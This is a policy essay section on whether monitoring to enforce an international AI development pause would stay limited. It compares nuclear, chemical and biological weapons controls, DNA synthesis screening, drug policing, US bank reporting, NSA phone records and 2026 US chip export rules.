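| Biological weapons | None worldwide | No routine international monitoring | A treaty without inspectors | A huge secret Soviet programme |
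| DNA synthesis | DNA made to order | Suppliers and their customers | Screening of orders | Suppliers fill disguised orders |
| Illegal drugs | Crops and common chemicals | Growers, dealers and users | Searches, raids, arrests | Supply persists |

**Nuclear weapons.** The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, which accept limits on weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. As Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for nuclear material from production to storage, keep cameras running at declared sites, and take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. The inspectors uncovered secret enrichment in Iran in the early 2000s and false declarations by North Korea in the 1990s.

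North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s but did not discover its weapons programme, because they were seldom allowed to look anywhere else. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency obtained wider rights to look for undeclared activity. An AI treaty that inspected only registered data centres would have the same weakness.

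Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom notes that no private group is believed ever to have had one. If one new nuclear power had been enough to destroy civilization, control would have failed in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The world survived the spread of these weapons partly because governments can deter each other. Governments didn't have to monitor the general public, because no private person could make the fissile material.

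**Chemical weapons.** The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members declare their weapons and certain industrial chemicals, and inspectors check the declarations. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. But declarations can be false. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the weapons it declared, but international investigators blamed its government for a sarin attack in 2017.

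In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. It had bought chemicals through front companies and built its own plant. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and Japan had no law against making sarin, so the attack is weak evidence of how well the present rules work. But ingredients with ordinary uses are much harder to control than plutonium, and a treaty aimed at states and industry might have missed the cult.

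Ordinary police work might have caught the cult before the Tokyo attack. Sarin killed seven people in Matsumoto in June 1994, and later that year the police found traces of it near the cult's compound, which gave them a suspect months before the attack. They needed to act faster on that evidence, which would not have required watching all of Japan's 125 million people.

**Biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. Verification is difficult because a tiny sample can grow into a stockpile and the equipment used to make weapons can also make vaccines. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.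 Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow didn't admit the truth until 1992.

Private groups have done far less harm with biology. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory. Since nobody controls the main input worldwide, the low death toll probably has more to do with how hard the work is and how few people want to do it. That protection is fragile if AI can replace some of the missing skill.

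**DNA synthesis.** Many companies that make DNA to order screen each request against a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Most do so voluntarily. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. No federal law at the time required every supplier to screen. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory.

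The voluntary system misses many orders it should catch. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The researchers did not assemble the virus, which would have taken considerable skill. Better software and a legal duty to use it could close some of the gaps while monitoring only the suppliers' customers. Benchtop machines that print DNA are a harder problem, because a laboratory that has one no longer needs to order from a supplier.

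**Illegal drugs.** The United Nations estimates that 316 million people used illegal drugs in 2023, when cocaine production reached a record of more than 3,700 tonnes. Police use informants, searches and raids against the many small producers and sellers, which is far more policing than prescribed medicines require. American officers made more than a million drug arrests a year throughout the 2010s.

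Both sides of the AI debate can cite drug policing. It supports Barnett's fear that governments facing many small offenders will adopt intrusive methods and keep them for decades. But drugs reach even prisoners, whom the authorities watch more closely than almost anyone else, which suggests that such methods would not be as reliable as a ban on superintelligence might require.

### Exceptions to the rule about scarce inputs

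Across these cases, limited monitoring has worked best when only a few parties could supply something essential. Another example is methaqualone, an illegal sedative sold as Quaaludes that was popular in the United States in the 1970s. Few factories in the world made the powder, and in the early 1980s American officials persuaded the countries that hosted them to stop production. The drug soon became scarce in the United States without officials having to find every user.

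Controls on methamphetamine ingredients were less successful. The United States and Mexico restricted the cold medicines that traffickers used to make the drug, and small American laboratories declined. But larger producers in Mexico switched to a method that used other chemicals, and the drug remained plentiful. A chokepoint stops production only if there is no practical way around it, and producers who are making money have a good reason to look for one.

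Scarce material kept private groups from getting nuclear weapons, but a determined state could build its own enrichment plant. Private groups have done little damage with biological weapons, even though nobody controls the essential input. A scarce input is therefore neither always enough nor always necessary. With only five cases, we also can't separate the effect of scarcity from the effects of deterrence, stigma and luck.

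Few factories can make AI chips, just as few can enrich uranium. But the chips are portable and have many civilian uses, and Al Ramiah and colleagues note that factories ship millions of them each year. Unlike someone with uranium or cocaine, the owner of a finished model can give away a copy and keep the original. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned that continued progress could put very harmful systems within reach of many actors and make governance much harder. AI would then move from the nuclear row of the table to somewhere below the drugs row.

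### Laser enrichment and the loss of a chokepoint

Nuclear control could face the same problem if uranium became easy to enrich. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope needed for a bomb, and separating it from the rest is the hard part.

Uranium enrichment has already become much easier once. The first American enrichment plants pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, in enormous buildings that used as much electricity as a city. Gas centrifuges use a few percent of that electricity for the same work, and the buildings that house them are much less conspicuous. Pakistan used centrifuges to make bomb material, and North Korea and Iran built secret centrifuge plants. Centrifuges therefore made it easier for states to get around nuclear controls. They did not enable small private groups to make a bomb, because they are still difficult to build and run.

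Laser enrichment, which scientists have worked on since the 1970s, uses light of a precise colour that affects one uranium isotope but not the other. The best-known versions seem to cost about as much as centrifuges, but nobody has proved that a cheap version using common equipment is impossible. If somebody found one, governments would have to rely instead on controlling natural uranium, which many countries mine.

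A participant in the LessWrong debate pointed out that physicists still do much of the research underlying laser enrichment openly. American regulators licensed a commercial laser enrichment plant in 2012. In 2000, South Korean government scientists used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it almost to weapons grade. The IAEA learned of the experiment only in 2004, when South Korea declared it. The amount was far too small for a bomb, but inspectors had missed the work even though South Korea was cooperative and open to them.

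Half a century of fairly free research has therefore left this chokepoint in place. That is encouraging for nuclear weapons but a poor guide to AI, because laser physicists have looked for cheaper enrichment for decades with modest results, while AI researchers cut the compute needed for a given result every year. Governments could leave laser research alone because it never made bombs easy to build, but they can't count on research into algorithms turning out the same way.

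### What Plan A's authors expect to go wrong

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that, under its own agreement, there is about a 10% chance that a secret project would build AI at the level of the top human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it. It puts the chance that the agreement will have collapsed or badly degraded by then at about 50%.

The first estimate, from *Additional research for Plan A*, is that a competent Chinese effort to hide chips, starting a year before the deal, could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the Americans clear evidence. In the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents when the world has 200 million. That is a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal, and monitoring makes it hard for the project to use legal AI systems for its research. In *Introducing Plan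 A*, Alexander reports that the group expects a project that hid 1.5% of compute to need more than a decade.

That decade depends on slowing research as well as counting chips. If algorithms improved at the rate Epoch AI and others have measured, they would make up for a thirtyfold disadvantage in about three and a half years, or in about 14 years at a quarter of that rate. The group says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the estimate remains very uncertain.

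There is also little evidence about detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for its finding that outsiders can detect a facility with about 10,000 H100 equivalents. Nobody has established how small a site must be to escape detection, and few people have studied sites whose owners try to hide them. A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents could do about a quarter of Grok 4's training in a year. If AI becomes dangerous only well above Grok 4's level, missing a few such sites is tolerable for now.

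*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that several verification methods could form an effective system together even if each has gaps. Suppose that satellite images, chip records and whistleblowers would each miss a secret project 30% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But a government could defeat all three by building underground, forging the records and frightening its staff, so the true figure would be higher.

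None of these checks involves watching the public. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research and counts loss of privacy among the drawbacks when it ranks them. Many target secret projects, declared organisations and registered chips. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

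A 10% risk is still high if success would be fatal, and that figure is for a single secret project. With five equally capable and independent projects, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 41%. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to demand more monitoring, but mainly of governments, chip factories and large electricity users. Cameras in Chinese homes would not reveal a Chinese government project, because that government would control the cameras.

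For a ban to work, detecting a violation also has to lead to a response that stops it. Inspectors caught North Korea violating its nuclear commitments, but it still built a bomb. *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't cover what should happen after a violation is discovered.

The 50% estimate further weakens the case for universal surveillance. If the two risks were independent, the chance that at least one would occur is 55%, and perfect detection of secret projects would lower that only to 50%. Most of the danger comes from governments that quarrel, lose interest or decide they would do better without the deal, and watching citizens more closely would not keep those governments in it.

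Alexander's examples are agreements that ended. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also cites the risk of an agreement ending as a reason to keep developing AI while it is in force, since a new race after a long freeze might be more chaotic. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a counterexample.

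An AI agreement that began in 2029 with a 50% chance of lasting until 2040 would have a one-in-eight chance of lasting 33 years, if the yearly risk of collapse stayed the same. Barnett's figures imply that training a human-level model on a home computer would become possible in 27 to 40 years if only hardware improved. A pause that held back research would therefore probably collapse before anyone had to choose between ending it and monitoring every home computer. If research continued at full speed, the same figures imply that the choice would come within about eight years, when the agreement would probably still be in force.

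## Whether limited monitoring stays limited

An AI agreement that lasted for years would leave governments with chip registers, inspectors and perhaps a connection to every large data centre. Critics can accept that monitoring a few companies would be enough at first and would do little harm, but they still expect the monitoring to spread to more people or purposes.

Monitoring may have to spread to stay effective, as when a limit on computing power must keep falling to give the same protection. Most predictions that a long pause would end in a police state are based on this kind of spread. Monitoring can also spread through function creep, in which officials find new uses for a power they already hold, even though the technology doesn't require them to. For example, tax inspectors might ask for the chip register, or the police might want to search a data centre's logs for drug dealers.

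One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether officials would still have wanted the change if the original danger had stopped growing. The answer matters because the remedy for one doesn't fix the other. Slower research would relieve the pressure to lower a limit as chips get cheaper, and a law against sharing data would keep a tax office from getting it.

### Fifty years of bank reports

Monitoring of American bank customers has spread in both ways. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to get records that would help in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, mainly of people who hid money in foreign accounts. In 1972 the Treasury made banks report cash transactions above $10,000. The Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1974, but two of the six justices in the majority warned that extending them significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions.

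The extensions came anyway:

- In 1986 Congress made money laundering a crime. It also became a crime to split up a deposit to avoid a report.
- In 1996 banks began to file a standard report on suspicious activity, usually above $5,000, without telling the customer.
- In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, Congress added counterterrorism to the law's purposes and told banks to verify the identity of new customers.
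- In 2021 Congress required an estimated 32 million companies to report who owned them.

In the 2023 fiscal year, banks and other businesses filed about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity.

The ban on splitting deposits was necessary because without it anyone could avoid a report by making two $6,000 deposits. Extending the monitoring to counterterrorism was function creep, though many people would approve of it. Officials wanted to trace terrorists' money, and a system for tracing other criminals' money already existed.

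The Internal Revenue Service later used the ban on splitting deposits to seize money from people whose deposits looked deliberately small, often without showing that they had done anything else wrong. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax reviewed a sample of these cases and found that, where the source of the money was clear, about nine in ten owners had earned it legally. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

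Inflation expanded the monitoring without anyone deciding to expand it. The Treasury kept the $10,000 threshold for the next half century, although $10,000 in 1972 bought about as much as $75,000 did in 2024. A chip rule could expand in the same way. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the price of computation keeps falling by 30% a year, the same computing power will cost about $5,000 after 13 years, and a limit fixed at that amount of computing power would cover an expensive home computer even if no official had lowered it.

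Officials have also cut back some of the rules. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, and these were nearly all the companies the rule had covered. But in the same month it ordered cheque-cashing and money-transfer businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, instead of the usual $10,000.

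### The rise and fall of a telephone database

The National Security Agency's (NSA) collection of telephone records grew faster than bank reporting and then mostly disappeared. By 2006, section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain records relevant to a terrorism investigation if a court that meets in secret approved. That year the court agreed that this power covered the NSA's bulk collection.

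In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the NSA's phone records programme was of little use and had no adequate legal basis in section 215. It reasoned that the records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the whole nation's calls could be "relevant" only if officials redefined the word (quoted in Techdirt, 2014). The board still believed that officials had acted in good faith. If so, a power to collect particular suspects' records grew into a power to collect nearly everyone's without anyone setting out to abuse it.

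The NSA also exceeded internal limits. Analysts were supposed to have reasonable suspicion about a number before they searched for its contacts, but in 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been checking incoming records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard.

The purpose was counterterrorism throughout, so strictly speaking this wasn't function creep. An older Drug Enforcement Administration programme fits the term better. From 1992 to 2013 it collected records of calls from the United States to as many as 116 countries. The agency built the database for drug cases, but investigators also used it after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

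The NSA's programme began to shrink after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked one of the court's orders in June 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. The section was about to expire, so Congress had to pass a law to keep any of these powers. It passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection that November. Phone companies then kept their own records, and the NSA could ask for the contacts of a particular suspect and the contacts of those contacts.

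Even under this narrower programme, the NSA received more than 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates, according to the oversight board, PCLOB. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million phone numbers, although the government counted only 11 targets that year. In 2018 the NSA found that phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive, and it deleted all the call records it had collected under the programme since 2015. It stopped the programme in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

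Monitoring can therefore be reversed, at least when it has few defenders. The telephone programme had found very little, so the agency lost little by ending it. Bank reports help the police in ordinary cases every day, which may be why they have lasted much longer. An AI monitoring system could likewise be harder to remove if it worked well.

### A camera network that the police could not use

A monitoring system should count as having stayed narrow only if it kept the same purpose for many years while officials had a good reason to want it for something else. If nobody was tempted to misuse the system, its record is weak evidence that limits on monitoring last.

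Germany's motorway toll for trucks comes close to meeting this standard. Since 2005, cameras on about 300 gantries have checked whether passing trucks have paid. The law forbids any other use of the data, including in criminal investigations, and the operator must immediately delete images of vehicles that owe nothing. Between 2008 and 2013 a truck driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways. The head of the Federal Criminal Police Office argued for access to the toll data, but his officers didn't get it. They put up their own licence-plate readers and caught the man in June 2013.

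The toll has since spread to lighter trucks and more roads, but its monitoring is still for collecting tolls. That restriction may have delayed the police in finding a dangerous man. It also didn't protect other drivers from monitoring, because police readers recorded their plates as they passed.

Arms inspectors have a mixed record of keeping to their stated purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency gained wider access after missing Iraq's weapons programme, but it still used that access to look for nuclear material. A separate United Nations mission searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, and in 1999 American officials acknowledged that their spies had worked undercover on its teams. A government that suspected AI inspectors of spying would have a reason to keep them out.

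### The chip rules of 2026

Alexander argues from experience that governments can monitor chips without sliding into dystopia. His main example is a set of American rules from January 2026. The official text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, had until then presumed that it would refuse licences to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. It now considers each application for the H200 and similar chips individually if the exporter meets several conditions:

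- The buyer must screen its own customers. The exporter must list any intended remote users who are based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company is.
- The chips must not serve military, military-intelligence or weapons work. A buyer that rents them out must not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the application didn't disclose, unless the bureau agrees.
- The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site.
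- An independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment, usually by testing a sample, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter says.

The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year and only about 28 more hours of form-filling.

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander observes that hardly anyone noticed these rules, and that as far as he knows, none of the people who called Plan A a threat to freedom objected to them. He thinks they were right not to object, since banks already check the identities of ordinary customers. His complaint about inconsistency is fair, but he makes the rules sound as if they bound chipmakers in general. They cover only certain exports to China and Macau, and they loosened an earlier restriction. They were also only six months old when he wrote, too recent to show that monitoring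 stays limited.

Someone who fears function creep can draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack of attention. If nobody noticed the rules, nobody was watching for the next extension either, and each rule could lead to another. Events since January give this reading some support. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to companies that use chips remotely. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that companies could otherwise get around the existing limits by using data centres in third countries.

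According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of the government's measure of chip performance, or roughly 760 H100s, each of which scores about 15,800. Most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence.

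Congress may add tracking of the chips themselves. The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are, through inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chip. An industry association called the requirement "potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), one of the bill's cosponsors says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could meet it.

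Some people already want the bill to go further. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that it would allow inspections at regular intervals, so a smuggler could move the chips before the inspectors arrived, and recommends inspections at random or at very short notice. The suggestion is sensible if the aim is to stop smuggling, but it also shows how the amount of monitoring considered necessary can grow, because every gap in a rule gives people a reason to make it stricter.

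Some controls have been loosened. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system and controlled some model weights. The government had already stopped enforcing it after protests from industry and allied countries. The firm still sees a long-term trend towards wider controls since October 2022. But chip companies and cloud providers have lawyers and lobbyists, and they know which rules affect them. Monitoring ordinary computer owners would affect far more people, most of whom would have much less influence over it.

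So far monitoring seems to have spread mostly out of necessity, to close loopholes, and only among companies. There are also signs of function creep, because a control that began as a security measure has become useful for industrial policy and revenue. To qualify under the January rule, an exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for chips, and sales to China can't exceed half of sales at home. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, it said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. The day before the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25% duty on some imported chips of this class. Chips made in Taiwan now had to pass through an American laboratory on their way to China, so the government could tax them.

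Alexander's other example supports the pessimists more than it supports him. In February 2026 a gunman killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned his ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's executives to discuss when they should report users. Alexander argues that chatbot companies already monitor conversations without Plan A, which would reduce the monitoring through zero data retention. But the episode is also a small case of function creep, because the company was checking whether users broke its rules and, after the shooting, a government wanted the same checks to help the police.

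### What outlasts the original reason

Monitoring might continue after the danger has passed, even if it is never put to a new use. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that home cameras, once installed, would be "difficult to dismantle". A longer extract in Salon (2013) includes a clause that Bostrom leaves out, in which Sanchez says the question arises "whether or not we have problems with the current use of that system". Sanchez was asking people to judge surveillance equipment by what a later government could do with it, so years of responsible use don't answer his concern.

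The NSA deleted several years of records from its telephone programme once it decided to, which shows that a database can be easier to remove than cameras. AI monitoring would include both databases and hardware. A government could quickly delete a chip register, but a shutdown mechanism built into every chip would remain until the chips wore out or somebody found a safe way to disable it.

Barnett's comparison with East German voters in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* is about habits. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch provide better evidence than voting patterns for the "social distrust" that he fears a pause regime would leave behind. They compared neighbouring East German counties where the Stasi, the secret police, had recruited different numbers of informers. Long after reunification, people in the counties with more informers trusted one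 another less and were less likely to vote.

In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Protesters began occupying its offices that December, and within months it no longer existed. It fell because the East German state was collapsing, and a worldwide regime might not give its opponents the same opportunity.

East Germany is relevant mainly to monitoring that makes people distrust one another. Counting chips in a warehouse doesn't do that. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research are closer to the East German case, because officials could ask researchers about their colleagues.

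### Designs that limit what monitors can learn

People who want monitoring to stay narrow have suggested several safeguards. Governments have experience with some of them, but mostly outside AI.

| Safeguard | Where people have used it | What remains a proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections that reveal only whether someone broke a rule | Radiation checks on missiles | Proof that a training run stayed within a limit |
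| AI monitors whose memory is erased | No known government inspection | Checks of code and data-centre logs |
| Sunset clauses | Section 215 | Expiry dates for chip registers and inspection powers |
| Independent oversight | Courts and PCLOB | A US-Chinese council to run an AI treaty |

Inspections that reveal very little go back to the Cold War. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked similar in its canister. American inspectors could measure neutrons outside the canister to distinguish the SS-20's three warheads from the SS-25's one, without seeing the missile's design. For AI, researchers have proposed cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how much computation a training run used without showing anyone the model.

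In August 2021 Apple announced a similar system for private phones. Its software would compare photographs, as people uploaded them to Apple's storage service, with a list of known images of child abuse. Apple would learn nothing about a user's pictures until about 30 of them matched. Security researchers objected that a government could order the company to add other images to the list, such as political ones, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. The software might have protected privacy well under the original list, but keeping unmatched photographs secret would not have protected users if the list changed.

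Yes-or-no answers don't guarantee privacy if officials can choose the questions. Each answer can halve the number of possible suspects, and 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, so 33 well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one person from everyone on earth. A law that limits officials to yes-or-no answers therefore also has to limit what they may ask and how often.

An AI monitor could read everything in a data centre, report only whether anyone had broken the rules, and then have its memory erased. Companies and governments might find such a monitor easier to accept than a human inspector, who can't unlearn a trade secret. They would still have to trust that the monitor was running the agreed software and that the operator had erased its memory. Erasure would also remove much of the evidence about why the monitor raised an alarm, making it harder for a wrongly accused company to defend itself.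 Keeping a sealed copy for appeals would solve that problem but leave a record that a later government could open.

Sunset clauses have a patchy record. Congress renewed section 215 several times between 2006 and 2011, before most of the public knew that the NSA was using it to collect phone records in bulk. The expiry date became useful in 2015 because Snowden had revealed the program by then. With AI, if the danger were still present when the monitoring powers expired, legislators would have to choose between renewing them and having no protection at all. It might be easier to set expiry dates for the records, so that inspectors deleted old information even if the inspections continued.

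Independent oversight is limited by how much the overseers know and how secure their positions are. The secret court repeatedly approved the telephone programme after hearing only the government's side. PCLOB later reached a very different conclusion, but in January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to make formal decisions.

An AI treaty could have overseers who are harder to dismiss. MIRI's draft would give the United States and China vetoes, so neither government could assign the inspectors a new task without the other's consent. That would be a strong barrier to function creep in the shared system, but it would not stop either government from building a copy to use on its own citizens.
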